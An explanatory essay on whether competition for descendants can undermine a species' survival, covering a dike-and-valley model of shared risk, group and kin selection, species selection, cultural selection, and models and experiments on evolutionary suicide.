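# Can the goal of human survival overcome competition for descendants?

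## How can the survival of a species conflict with the success of its members?

Biologists measure an organism's success by the descendants it leaves, usually compared with other members of its species. A member can get ahead of the others by doing something that makes the species more likely to die out, even though every member loses if that happens. Economists and political theorists study the same pattern among people, such as when two states each build a dangerous weapon for fear of falling behind the other.

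Popular writing about nature often confuses the survival of a species with the success of its members, as when it credits a pair of breeding rabbits with helping their species along. *Evolving to Extinction*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the ratio of sons to daughters to explain why biologists stopped talking this way. Suppose the mothers in one group each bear two sons and two daughters, while the mothers in another each bear one son and three daughters. One male can father the young of many females, so the second group ends up with 50% more grandchildren from the same number of children. But every child has one father and one mother, so where sons are scarce, each son has more children on average than each daughter. A mother in the second group who bears only sons therefore gets more grandchildren than her neighbours. Her descendants inherit the tendency, and males become more common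 until the advantage disappears. Although this doesn't threaten the group with extinction, it shows that natural selection can move a population away from a sex ratio that would make it grow faster.

### The basic terms

A valley of farms below a river dike can supply a plain case of each term.

A lineage is an individual, family or group together with all its descendants: the couple who first settled one of the farms, say, with their children, their grandchildren and everyone who comes after. (Geneticists often mean something narrower. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define a genetic lineage as all the copies of a gene that descend from one new mutation.)

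Absolute fitness is how many descendants a lineage leaves. If a family of ten becomes a family of twelve in the next generation, its absolute fitness is 1.2. Relative fitness is how that number compares with those of other lineages in the same population. If the population of the family's valley also grew by a fifth, the family has kept pace, but if it grew by half, the family has fallen behind even though it has more members than before.

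A shared risk is the chance of a disaster that would hit every lineage at once, whoever caused it. Here it is the chance that the dike breaks and the river floods the valley. A sound dike is a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. A family that never helps repair the dike is a free rider, someone who enjoys a public good and leaves the work to others. Yudkowsky connects the threat of extinction with an experiment in which a student appeared to have an epileptic seizure. A lone bystander helped 85% of the time, but when there were five bystanders, help came only 31% of the time. The five may have been free riding, or each may have assumed that someone else had already gone to help.

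Restraint is giving up a competitive gain because taking it would raise the shared risk. For example, a farmer shows restraint if she could water her fields by cutting a channel through the dike but doesn't, because that would weaken the dike for everybody.

### A hundred lineages

Suppose 100 families of equal size live in a valley protected by a dike. Each family can cut a channel that gives it 5% more descendants but adds a 1% chance that the dike fails and everyone dies.

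If one family acts alone, the valley survives with probability 0.99, and if the valley survives, the family has 1.05 times as many descendants as it would otherwise have had. The family's expected number of descendants (the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is therefore multiplied by 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395. This is a gain of almost 4%, even after accounting for the chance that the family dies.

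The other 99 families see it differently because they bear most of the risk and get none of the gain. A 1% chance of losing all 100 families is an expected loss of one family, and the family with the channel bears only a hundredth of that loss.

If all 100 families cut channels, their 5% advantages cancel out, because the valley can feed only so many people. But if each channel independently carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, the chance that anyone survives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the families have accepted a 63% chance of extinction for no relative gain.

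Even a family that foresaw this would do better to cut, whether or not the others held back. If the other 99 cut, a family that also cuts can expect about 0.37 times as many descendants as it would have had in a valley without channels, compared with about 0.35 times as many if it refrains. Refraining makes the valley slightly more likely to survive, but if the valley does survive, the family will have lost ground to the others.

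The 37% chance of survival depends on each channel adding its own risk. If a single hidden weakness determined whether the dike failed, the dike would either give way at the first cut or withstand any number of them, and the chance of survival would stay at 99%. That would also change the private calculation, since a family whose neighbours had already cut channels would add no danger by cutting another. The conflict is sharpest when each competitor adds a little danger.

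### What natural selection compares

"Competition for descendants" can mean natural selection, which doesn't require anyone to want anything, or the choices of an agent who wants descendants and can think ahead. The example has a different outcome under each meaning.

Natural selection first. Suppose the families differ in an inherited tendency to cut channels. The standard model in population genetics tracks the share of the population that each type makes up. As Smith and colleagues set it out, a type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its own fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population:

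next share = present share × (own fitness ÷ average fitness)

A shared risk multiplies everyone's fitness by the same factor, so the factor cancels when we calculate each type's share of the next generation. Whenever the valley survives, the channel-cutting type gains 5% on the others, whether the channel carries a 1% or a 50% risk of extinction. If the dike breaks, there is no next generation, so there are no shares to compare.

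The usual models leave out extinction. Smith and colleagues point out that a model which uses only relative fitness takes the size of the population as given, so the population never shrinks however badly its members are doing. Modellers have a good reason for working this way, because a type whose absolute fitness stayed above 1 forever would multiply without limit, whereas real populations run out of room. But anyone studying extinction has to put the size of the population back into the model.

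Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene", which makes its bearer die to save the whole species from some disaster. The gene becomes rarer with each rescue, because the bearer dies while everyone who lacks the gene benefits as much as the bearer's surviving relatives do. If such disasters come regularly, the gene disappears, and later the species does too. The argument assumes a single population in which everyone is saved or lost together, so it needs more care when a species is divided into groups that live or die separately.

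A large body of theory seems to contradict all this, because it finds that natural selection does produce caution about large, shared dangers. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha, 2011) gives a simple case. Animals of type A always leave five offspring. Animals of type B leave nine in a good year and one in a bad year, and the two kinds of year are equally likely, so both types average five. If each B animal's luck is separate, as it might be with predators, good and bad luck cancel out in a large population and neither type gains on the other. If all the Bs have the same good and bad years, A outgrows B. Over ten years, five good and five bad, the Bs multiply by 9 to the fifth power, about 59,000, while the As multiply by 5 to the tenth, nearly 9.8 million. Because growth compounds, a bad year, when B leaves a fifth as many offspring as A, outweighs a good year, when it leaves less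 than twice as many.

Economists call a risk aggregate when it hits everyone exposed to it at once. In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2021) describe a consensus from decades of work that natural selection should make creatures especially wary of such risks. In their example, each member of a population can either leave one offspring for certain or take a gamble that yields four or a quarter with equal chances, with the same result for everyone who gambles. In the long run, the population stays level if all play safe or if all gamble, but grows by 25% a generation if half gamble and half play safe.

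These results depend on part of the population being safe. Type A takes over because the bad years that harm type B don't harm type A, and the mixed population grows because half of it isn't exposed to the risk. But if the dike fails, a cautious family drowns with the reckless ones, so its caution doesn't increase its share of the population. The term "aggregate risk" covers both situations, and natural selection favors caution only in the first.

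Okasha also reports a result by the biologist John McNamara that is relevant to near-disasters. To find which type natural selection favours, we must weight each kind of year by its probability divided by the whole population's average number of offspring in such a year. Years in which almost everyone fails to reproduce therefore count for far more than their frequency suggests, because the few who get through them supply most of the next generation. We should expect living things to be rather good at outlasting their neighbours in a famine, but the ability to make famines rarer for everybody brings no relative gain to those who have it.

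### What foresight changes

Suppose a farmer wants as many descendants as possible and cares about nothing else. If the valley floods, she will have none. She can take that outcome into account before it happens, which natural selection cannot do.

If g is the gain in descendants and r is the added risk of extinction, cutting the channel multiplies the farmer's expected descendants by (1 + g)(1 − r). She should cut only if the result is above 1, which requires r to be below g ÷ (1 + g). For a gain of 5%, the limit is a risk of about 4.8%, so she would refuse at a risk of 5%. Natural selection would spread a tendency to cut even at a 50% risk of extinction, in whatever valleys were left.

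Foresight narrows the conflict, because a farmer who knows the risk will forgo gains too small to justify it. One who mistakes a 6% risk for a 2% risk will still cut in good conscience. When the risk is below the limit a farsighted farmer would accept, the conflict is as bad as before. If each of 100 such farmers faces a 1% risk, each has reason to cut without making any mistake, and together they reduce the chance of survival to 37%. Each would have 2.7 times as many expected descendants if all had held back. Even if they all signed an agreement to hold back, each would still gain by breaking it.

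Perhaps the trouble is that the farmer cares about the expected number of descendants, which is a strange goal over many generations. Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches certainty. In one of their examples, a population grows by 10% in nine years out of ten and shrinks to 30% of its size in the tenth. Its expected size rises by 2% a year, but because growth compounds, the population typically shrinks by more than 3% a year over a long run. The average rises only because of a few lucky histories in which bad years were very rare.

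The lone channel-cutter is in the same position if her family repeats the choice in every generation. After 500 generations, with unlimited land, her expected number of descendants has grown about 260 million times, but the chance that anyone is alive is below 1%. Someone who wanted her lineage to last, and cared little about its size, would leave the dike alone even if the risk were only 1% per generation.

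That is a better goal, but she can do little to achieve it unless the other families hold back too. If the other 99 families cut, her restraint raises the valley's chance of survival from 36.6% to 37.0%. If the valley survives, her family is about 5% behind the others, and it falls further behind each time the families face the same choice.

This leaves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether evolution could produce creatures that care about the survival of their species, when restraint leaves them with fewer descendants in every history in which the species survives. One proposed route is group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have more of it survive or grow better than other groups. The second question is whether people who already have that concern, whatever its source, can act on it while their rivals do not.

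## Does natural selection ever favour a trait because it saves the species?

Many biologists in the mid-twentieth century assumed that natural selection works for the good of the group or the species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* lists Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, among those who assumed this, often without noticing that selection among individuals does not guarantee it.

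In 1871 Charles Darwin observed that a man who would rather die than betray his comrades often leaves no children to inherit his noble nature. He suggested that such men might still become common, because a tribe with many of them would defeat most other tribes. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, who later combined Darwin's theory with genetics, accepted that selection between groups could work this way but doubted that it mattered much.

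### Wynne-Edwards and his critics

Vero Wynne-Edwards, a British zoologist, turned the loose assumption into a theory in a 1962 book. He argued that animals use their social behaviour to keep their numbers at a level their food supply can support, so some breed less than they could. An animal that holds back leaves fewer descendants than a neighbour that doesn't, so he concluded that the habit must have spread by group selection.

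The biologist John Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, asked how likely this was. He later told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, that he and three other biologists had discussed the theory in Oxford and all thought it interesting but false.

Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8* describes an imaginary model from his paper. A single fertilised female mouse settles each haystack, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then all the mice leave, mate across the whole population, and settle new haystacks. Aggressive mice outcompete docile ones within a haystack, but they also slow the population's growth there, so more mice leave an all-docile haystack than leave the others.

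In this model the docile gene can last only if enough haystacks contain no aggressive mice. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 9* fairly objects that Maynard Smith assumed a single aggressive gene among a haystack's founders would wipe out the docile gene before the mice left. If docile mice only became rarer in mixed haystacks, group selection would have more variation to act on. But the assumption becomes more accurate the longer a group stays together, and animals in the wild may stay together far longer than a haystack lasts.

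Richard Dawkins later called the underlying problem "subversion from within". A group in which every animal is restrained does well until a selfish mutant appears and free-rides on the others' restraint. The mutant's descendants then take over. Because individuals usually reproduce much faster than groups do, this can happen long before the group's success affects which traits spread.

George C. Williams attacked the theory from another side in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He wanted biologists to distinguish what a trait evolved to do from any other benefits it happens to have. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson have spent much of their careers defending group selection against Williams, but their *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011) endorses this part of his case and repeats two of his examples. Earthworms improve the soil, but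 their guts evolved because guts nourish the worms. A flying fish would die if it never came back down to the water, but its weight didn't evolve for that purpose, since there were never any weightless fish for heavy ones to compete with.

A trait that benefits a group may have nothing to do with group selection. Sober and Wilson argue that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level, so a trait is an adaptation for helping groups only if it evolved because groups that had it did better than groups that lacked it. Group selection can also occur without producing such an adaptation. If selfishness takes over completely despite some group selection against it, the outcome is not an adaptation for the good of the group.

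The sex ratio is an important case in which selection between individuals outweighs selection between groups. By Fisher's argument, parents gain by investing in whichever sex is getting less than half of the total investment. If a son took half as many resources to raise as a daughter, the population would settle at two sons for every daughter. In *Evolving to Extinction*, Yudkowsky uses the human sex ratio at birth as a test. Boys and girls are born in roughly equal numbers, so if groups with more girls ever had an advantage in human evolution, it was too weak to overcome the advantage to individual parents.

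### Hamilton's rule

Maynard Smith and his friends in Oxford didn't think that all self-sacrifice was a mystery. William Hamilton had just worked out how a gene for helping others could spread, and they coined the term "kin selection" to keep his idea apart from Wynne-Edwards's. Hamilton's rule is that natural selection favours a gene for helping when

r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring that those it helps will have, and r is the relatedness between them. In the simplest version, r is the probability that both carry copies of the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. A gene that costs its bearer one child can therefore spread if it gives siblings more than two extra children, or cousins more than eight.

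Animals do help relatives more. In various bird species, some adults help other pairs raise their chicks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they are much more likely to help relatives than unrelated pairs.

Hamilton realised in the 1970s that helping could also evolve between non-relatives, because r could measure any tendency for helpers to benefit other helpers more than they benefit the average member of the population. For example, a gene that made animals generous and made them prefer a certain feeding ground would create this tendency, because generous animals would end up feeding together.

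This broader meaning of r connects kin selection with group selection. If helpers mostly live among other helpers, some groups must contain more helpers than others, which group selection requires. Hamilton's measure, "inclusive fitness", adds an individual's effects on others' offspring, weighted by r, to its own offspring. Sober and Wilson agree with their opponents that helping has the higher inclusive fitness exactly when selection between groups is stronger than selection within them. Both sides therefore predict the same outcome, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what to call it. Some biologists call it an adaptation of the individual, because individuals behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, while Sober and Wilson call it an adaptation of the group.

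### Two groups and one group

George Price, an American who took up population genetics in the late 1960s, found an equation that separates the two kinds of selection. It can be written:

w × Δx = Cov(W, X) + E(W × ΔX)

Lowercase letters refer to the whole population and capitals to a single group. X is the share of restrained members in a group, W is the average number of offspring per member of that group, and ΔX is the change in X from one generation to the next. On the left, w is the average number of offspring per member of the whole population, and Δx is the change in the overall share of restrained members, which is what we want to know.

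Cov(W, X) measures selection between groups. It is the covariance between a group's fitness and its share of restrained members, so it is positive if groups with more restraint leave more offspring, and zero if all groups are alike. E(W × ΔX) measures selection within groups. It is the average, over all groups, of the change in each group's share of restrained members multiplied by that group's fitness. Larger groups count for more in both terms.

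Suppose that restraint helps everyone in a group, but a restrained member has 0.3 fewer offspring than a selfish member of the same group. A selfish member has 1 + 2X offspring, where X is the fraction of the group that is restrained. One group of 100 starts with 80% restrained members, and another group of 100 starts with 20%.

| | Restrained at start | Offspring of restrained | Offspring of selfish | Restrained afterwards |
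|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly restrained group | 80% | 184 | 52 | 78.0% |
| Mostly selfish group | 20% | 22 | 112 | 16.4% |
| The two groups together | 50% | 206 | 164 | 55.7% |
| All 200 in one group | 50% | 170 | 200 | 45.9% |

The share of restrained individuals falls within each group but rises overall, because the mostly restrained group has 236 offspring and the mostly selfish group has 134. In the Price equation, selection between groups adds 8.3 percentage points to the overall share and selection within groups subtracts 2.6, for a net gain of 5.7.

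When all 200 live in one group, selfish and restrained members benefit equally from restraint. With no differences between groups, the covariance is zero, which leaves only the within-group loss of 4.1 points. The population still has 370 offspring in total, so restraint is as good for the population as before, and it loses only because its benefits no longer go mainly to those who practise it.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Each restrained member adds a total of two offspring, shared among everyone in its group, so the benefit b is 2, and the cost c is 0.3. With two groups, the average restrained member lives in a group that is 68% restrained, and the average selfish member lives in one that is 32% restrained. The difference, 0.36, is r. Restraint spreads because r × b is 0.72, which is greater than c. With one group, both kinds of member live in the same surroundings, so r is zero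 and restraint loses, even though its total benefit is almost seven times its cost.

If the groups in the example never mix and can grow without limit, restraint spreads only for a while. The overall share of restrained members rises to about 66% after four generations and then starts to fall, because by then nearly everyone belongs to the group that began with 80%, and selfish members are taking it over from within. If everyone were shuffled at random into new groups of 100 each generation, r would fall to about 0.01 and restraint would start to decline straight away. For restraint to last, something has to keep bringing restrained members together, or groups have to die out and be replaced by others often enough to make up for restraint's losses within groups.

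Viruses may meet that condition. A virus that multiplies quickly beats its slower rivals inside a patient, but it may kill the patient before it can infect anyone else. Yudkowsky treats this as a real case of group selection, in which each patient's viruses make up a group. Patients are numerous and the groups inside them are short-lived, so selection has many groups to act on.

### When everyone is in the same group

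For a given trait, a group consists of individuals whose behaviour affects one another's fitness. Sober and Wilson give the example of a herd in which every zebra is fast and another in which every zebra is slow. The fast herd does better, but this isn't group selection, because in the example a zebra's chance of escape depends only on its own speed.

By this definition, when a danger threatens a whole species, the group is the whole species, even if its members live in many separate tribes. A tribe whose restraint makes the disaster less likely protects every other tribe as much as itself. But only the restrained tribe bears the burden, so the covariance between restraint and a tribe's success is zero or negative. Group selection could still favour restraint that reduces the risk of a local disaster, such as the failure of a dike that protects a single valley, if there were many valleys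 and settlers from the surviving ones moved into the ruined ones.

Yudkowsky's "Frodo gene" has the same problem. It saves the whole species, and Hamilton's rule measures relatedness (r) against the species average. The hero's relatedness to those saved is therefore zero, so the size of the benefit (b) makes no difference.

The gene becomes rarer among the survivors, even though the hero would have died in the disaster anyway, and so loses nothing by the sacrifice, and even though a few copies of the gene survive instead of none. Those two facts would matter to a hero who could think ahead.

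For the same reason, merging separate populations can be dangerous. Some male mice carry a gene on the male sex chromosome that makes all their offspring sons, and every son inherits it. The gene leaves twice as many copies of itself as the ordinary version, even as females become scarce. Yudkowsky reports a speculation that group selection keeps it rare, presumably because mouse populations in which it spreads die out and others replace them. If mice learned to fly and formed a single breeding population, he suggests, the gene would spread to all of them and the species would disappear. This is a thought experiment about one unusual gene, but it shows how a harmful trait that would destroy only one of many separate populations could destroy the whole species if they merged.

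Some biologists say group selection occurs whenever the make-up of a group affects its members' fitness. Sober and Wilson point out that, by this definition, it can occur even if there is only one group. But the share of restrained members in the single group of 200 still falls from 50% to 45.9%, whichever definition is used.

### Alexander's claim

In *Applying the Biological View of Morality*, a chapter of his book *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), the American evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander argues that natural selection has never operated to prevent a species from going extinct. In his view, whether a species survives is an accidental effect of competition among individuals and families. He infers that no species has traits that evolved to prevent its own extinction.

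Jonathan Schell, who wrote about nuclear war, had compared the arms race to lemmings heading for the sea. Alexander thought the comparison was ironic. Lemmings probably enter the water to look for new places to live, because even a poor chance of reaching one is better than staying where the food has run out. People once believed that they drowned themselves to relieve overpopulation, but a tendency to do that would disappear along with the lemmings that had it. Humans really were endangering their own species, he wrote, because each person thought that supporting their government in the arms race was in their own interest.

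Alexander claims that natural selection has never acted to prevent extinctions and that no species has a trait designed for that purpose. Evidence from plants challenges the first claim more than the second.

### Selection among species

A species can split into several or go extinct, much as an individual can reproduce or die. If a trait affects how often either happens, it will become more or less common among species. Biologists call this species selection. It can happen without any conflict between groups within a species.

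The nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes, provides some of the best evidence. Most flowers have both male and female organs, and many plants can fertilise themselves. Others have a chemical system, called self-incompatibility, that rejects their own pollen, so they need a partner. Self-incompatibility persists even though a plant that loses it can reproduce alone, and flowering plants have lost it many times.

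Goldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Species Selection Maintains Self-Incompatibility*, found that nightshade species that cannot fertilise themselves diversify significantly faster (the rate at which species split minus the rate at which they go extinct) than those that can. They concluded that strong species selection offsets the short-term advantage of being able to self-fertilise. UC San Diego's *Nightshades' Mating Habits Strike Uneasy Evolutionary Balance* (2010) describes this as a benefit to a species' long-term survival.

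A simple model shows what this balance requires. Let s be the share of species that have the trait. Suppose these species diversify faster than the others by an amount d, and that a fraction q of them lose the trait in each period. Diversification then raises the share by d × s × (1 − s), and losses reduce it by q × s. The two balance when

s = 1 − q/d

If d were 4% per million years and q were 1%, three quarters of species would have the trait in the long run. If q were above 4%, the trait would vanish however much it helped species to last. Species selection can therefore preserve a trait only if individual selection destroys it slowly enough. (The percentages are invented, and the model assumes that species never regain the trait.)

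This makes Alexander's first claim look too strong. If Goldberg and colleagues are right, differences in how species multiply and die out have helped to keep a trait in existence for millions of years. But species selection isn't needed to explain why a plant would evolve a system for rejecting its own pollen. Inbred offspring are often weak, so a plant can gain descendants by avoiding them. Species selection removed many of the species that had lost the system, but it need not have produced the system. A high rate of diversification also doesn't imply a low risk of extinction, because a group of species can grow by splitting often even if many of them die out.

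Competition with other species can make this kind of selection stronger. Haldane suggested in 1939 that a species could become so efficient that it eats all its food and starves. *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* (Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, 2007) models a milder version, in which members of one species waste energy fighting each other over breeding sites. In one case, a species living alone evolves to put about 9% of its energy into fighting, which reduces its numbers only slightly. If it shares its resources with a peaceful species, it goes extinct before its fighting reaches that level.

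Rankin and colleagues then simulated communities of many species that differed in how much their members could gain by fighting. When fighting was very wasteful, the median incentive to fight fell from 3.5 (on the model's scale) to 1.6 among species that evolved in isolation, and to 0.6 among species that competed with one another. The species that survived were those whose members had little to gain by fighting, perhaps because their food was too scattered to defend, rather than those whose members gave up an advantage for the sake of the species.

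It is hard to tell how often this happens in nature. Rankin and colleagues acknowledge that destructive selfishness might be rare among living species because it drove the species that had it extinct, or because individuals seldom gained enough from it to endanger their species. They do cite cases in which selection among individuals appears to have harmed or destroyed populations.

A trait that makes a species safer from extinction can also make it lose to other species. Biologists since Fisher have suspected that sexual reproduction is common partly because species without sex go extinct more often. But Rankin and colleagues describe work on rotifers, tiny aquatic animals, in which more sexual reproduction made a species more likely to lose to a competitor. Species selection favours whatever helps species persist and multiply in their present surroundings, and over a short period this may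 be the opposite of what helps them in the long run.

Even if species selection is strong, it can do little about a new danger. It works only when many species have faced a similar danger for long enough that some died out and others replaced them. *Homo sapiens* is a single species, and no earlier species faced nuclear weapons, so species selection has had no chance to favour species that handle them well.

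### Selection among cultures

Cultural group selection is faster, because people can change their customs within a lifetime and nobody has to die for a custom to spread. Human groups have different customs, which children and newcomers pick up from the people around them. If some customs help a group to win wars, feed its members or attract migrants, they will spread as the group grows or as its neighbours copy it. The Price equation still applies, with X as the share of people who follow a custom.

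Culture can also weaken subversion from within. If people punish those who break a local rule, following the rule may be the best choice for each person, whatever the rule is. Groups can then keep different rules for a long time, and those with better rules can expand. Sober and Wilson note that group selection can act when several patterns of behaviour are each stable in this way, even if no one is an altruist.

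This could explain why strangers in a large society cooperate more than kin selection would lead us to expect, and why some customs protect a group from local disasters. If ten islands depend on their forests and the people of three cut theirs down, settlers from the other seven may move in and bring a rule against cutting. But if the damage done on each island ruined the climate of all ten, the islands with careful customs would suffer along with the rest, and their customs would give them no advantage. Their neighbours might still copy them if they saw the danger coming, but the custom would then spread through foresight rather than through differences in survival.

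Worse, competition between groups can favour habits that increase the danger to the species. Darwin's brave tribesmen prosper because they beat other tribes. Alexander thought that humans had evolved to form exclusive groups, fiercely loyal to their own members and hateful towards others, and that this had led to an arms race with weapons that could kill everyone. In Prosocial World's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, Wilson accepts that adaptations above the level of the individual need special conditions. Competition between groups may provide those conditions for adaptations that help a nation without providing them for any that help the species.

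For this reason, Alexander was doubtful about proposals to end the arms race by extending loyalty to all humanity. Such proposals require people to behave as if they had evolved by group selection in one large group, which he considered logically impossible. He thought universal loyalty had no precedent and that nobody had proposed an adequate way to bring it about, but he did not consider it impossible. He also saw one advantage in holding it up as an ideal. People who depend on each other risk their reputations if they are much less generous than most of the others, so concern for reputation can spread higher standards.

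A trait may save a species without having evolved for that purpose, just as a worm's gut improves the soil. People evolved to fear their own deaths and to protect their children, and they can work out that a disaster that kills everyone would kill their children too. Alexander expected people to act together against extinction only if they understood the danger clearly enough to see it as a threat to themselves and those they love.

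## Can competition among individuals drive a population to extinction?

Natural selection can cause extinction as well as fail to prevent it. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when a trait spreads because it benefits its carriers and the population dies out as a result. This happens in many mathematical models and a few laboratory experiments, but the evidence from the wild is much weaker.

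Forest trees show how competition could start to drive a population towards extinction. A tree that grows slightly taller than its neighbours gets more light and shades them, so it leaves more offspring. After many generations every tree is tall and none gets more light than the others, but each now puts more energy into wood and less into seeds. Dieckmann and Ferrière's *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (2004) credits Haldane with first explaining in 1932 that such competition could end in extinction.

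In the last step they describe, a mutant appears that could not sustain a population of its own but does well while the ordinary type is common. Its descendants multiply and displace the ordinary type, and without it they die out too.

### A model of overharvesting

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, model a population of consumers that all live on the same resource, as grazing animals might live on one kind of plant. In slightly simplified notation, the consumers' growth rate per head is

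e × s × N − m − k × C

Here N is the density of the resource and C is the density of consumers. Each consumer harvests the resource with intensity s and turns food into offspring with efficiency e. Consumers die at a basic rate m, plus an extra rate k × C because they compete with each other.

A mutant that harvests harder has a larger s than its neighbours but faces the same N and C, so it always grows faster than they do. It also leaves less food, but this affects all consumers equally. Natural selection therefore keeps raising s.

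The resource has a weakness of its own. Its birth rate per head falls when it becomes scarce, as might happen to plants too far apart to pollinate each other. Biologists call this an Allee effect. In the model, the resource dies out if its density falls below an eighth of its normal level, even if there are no consumers. Solving the equations with Parvinen and Dieckmann's parameter values gives these stable densities:

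| Harvesting intensity | Resource | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 4.283 (the limit) | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The number of consumers rises with harvesting intensity up to about 3, then falls, but even beyond that point each consumer gains by harvesting harder than the rest. The consumers all die if the intensity passes a limit, at which the resource has 29% of its unharvested density and the consumers have about 60% of their peak numbers.

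### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Some destructive contests shrink a population but don't eliminate it by themselves. In a 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, large animals beat small ones, but the habitat can support fewer large animals. Dieckmann and Ferrière explain that if the advantage of size is big enough and its disadvantage small enough, the animals keep getting larger and the population keeps shrinking, but it never reaches zero. Extinction then requires something else, such as a run of bad luck that a bigger population would have survived.

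For evolution to carry a population straight over the edge, its stable density has to drop suddenly to zero at some value of the trait, as it does in the overharvesting model. A population whose density would fall smoothly to zero is safe from this kind of suicide. The proof for the simplest case is short. Suppose a population with trait x grows, per head, at the rate

r × (x − c − N/K)

where c is the lowest value of the trait at which it can survive, and r and K are positive constants. Growth stops when N = K × (x − c), so the density falls smoothly to zero as x approaches c. A rare mutant with trait y, living among N of the ordinary type, grows at the rate

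r × (y − c − N/K) = r × (y − x)

This is positive only if y is greater than x, so natural selection pushes the trait away from the edge. A population near the edge is so sparse that its members hardly compete, so the mutants that spread are those that would do best in an almost empty habitat.

Evolutionary suicide requires both a sudden drop and natural selection that pushes the population towards it. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) derives the full conditions and shows that the process can occur even in a population with no internal structure.

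Prey can evolve to be so cautious that their population dies out. *Evolutionary suicide of prey* (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018) revisits a different 1994 model by Matsuda and Abrams, in which animals can spend less time feeding to avoid predators. Predators then catch less, so fewer of them are busy eating and more are hunting. This makes feeding even more dangerous for each animal, which favours still more timid animals that have still fewer young. Eventually the prey population crashes. This happens only if the number of predators doesn't depend much on this prey. Otherwise, predators would starve as the prey became scarce, and the pressure on the prey would ease.

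A manager watching the population might get some warning, because in the overharvesting model both species decline before the crash. But if the consumers don't harm each other directly (k = 0), the crash comes at a much lower harvesting intensity, about 0.224, and follows large swings in numbers instead of a steady decline.

### Bacteria that cheat

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound. A small minority become spores that can survive starvation, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants, which researchers call cheaters, form few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

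Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put mixtures of cheaters and normal bacteria through several rounds of starvation, spore formation and germination. Some cheaters persisted, while others drove themselves extinct. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reported that the whole population died out in most experiments that mixed the two types. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, summarise the laboratory work more cautiously, saying that cheaters have repeatedly spread fast and that in some cases the population crashed or died out. In their own experiments, the advantage of cheating generally shrank or disappeared if the bacteria had previously grown with little food.

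Bacteria can also destroy a population by fighting. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, collected nine natural strains from widely separated places and tested all 36 pairs. Each strain could form spores well alone. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly suppressed the other. In most pairs, the two strains also harmed each other and the total number of spores fell, sometimes to zero.

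These experiments show that living things can do what the models predict, but they can't show how often this happens in nature, because the experimenters chose the strains, mixed them thoroughly and kept each population isolated.

### Genes that spread by harming the population

Competition for mates could also drive a population to extinction. *Possible ecological risks of transgenic organism release when transgenes affect mating success* (Muir and Howard, 1999) models what would happen if genetically engineered fish escaped into a wild population. In the model, an added gene, which Muir and Howard called a Trojan gene, gets males more mates by making them larger, but also makes their offspring less likely to survive.

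Such a gene can spread if the males' mating advantage outweighs the survival cost to both sexes. Suppose carriers survive v times as often as other fish, and male carriers get M times as many matings. Half the copies of the gene are in females, who gain nothing from it, so a rare gene spreads if

v × (M + 1) ÷ 2 > 1

If v is 0.7 and M is 4, the result is 1.75, so the gene's share of the population grows by 75% in the first generation. Once every male has the gene, the mating advantage disappears, but every fish is still only 70% as likely to survive as before. A population that could previously have grown by 20% a generation when uncrowded will now shrink by 16% a generation and die out. One that could have grown by 60% can still grow by 12%, so it will survive in smaller numbers. I made up these figures to show the mechanism. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, reports that in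 Muir and Howard's model, releasing 60 engineered fish among 60,000 wild ones led to extinction in 40 generations.

Their prediction depends on how the fish mate. *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* reports one test of the assumption that big males have a mating advantage. In paternity tests on 1,138 young from engineered and wild carp, both small and large males fathered offspring, and size gave no advantage in fertilisation. Carp spawn in groups, which may explain why size didn't matter for them as it had in earlier work on medaka, a small fish.

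A gene that distorts the sex ratio can spread without helping its carriers compete for mates. Hamilton analysed such genes in 1967. Suppose that one male in 1,000 carries the mouse gene mentioned earlier, which makes all his offspring sons. If all males have equally many offspring, the ratio of carriers to ordinary males doubles every generation. After ten generations, about half of males carry the gene. After fifteen, 97% do, and fewer than 2% of the offspring that generation produces are daughters.

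The proof about gradual decline doesn't apply to these genes, because it assumes that competition eases as numbers fall. A carrier of the sex-ratio gene has twice as many sons as his rivals whether the population contains a million animals or a hundred. Competition also stays as strong in any contest where the prize goes to whoever is ahead, however few competitors remain.

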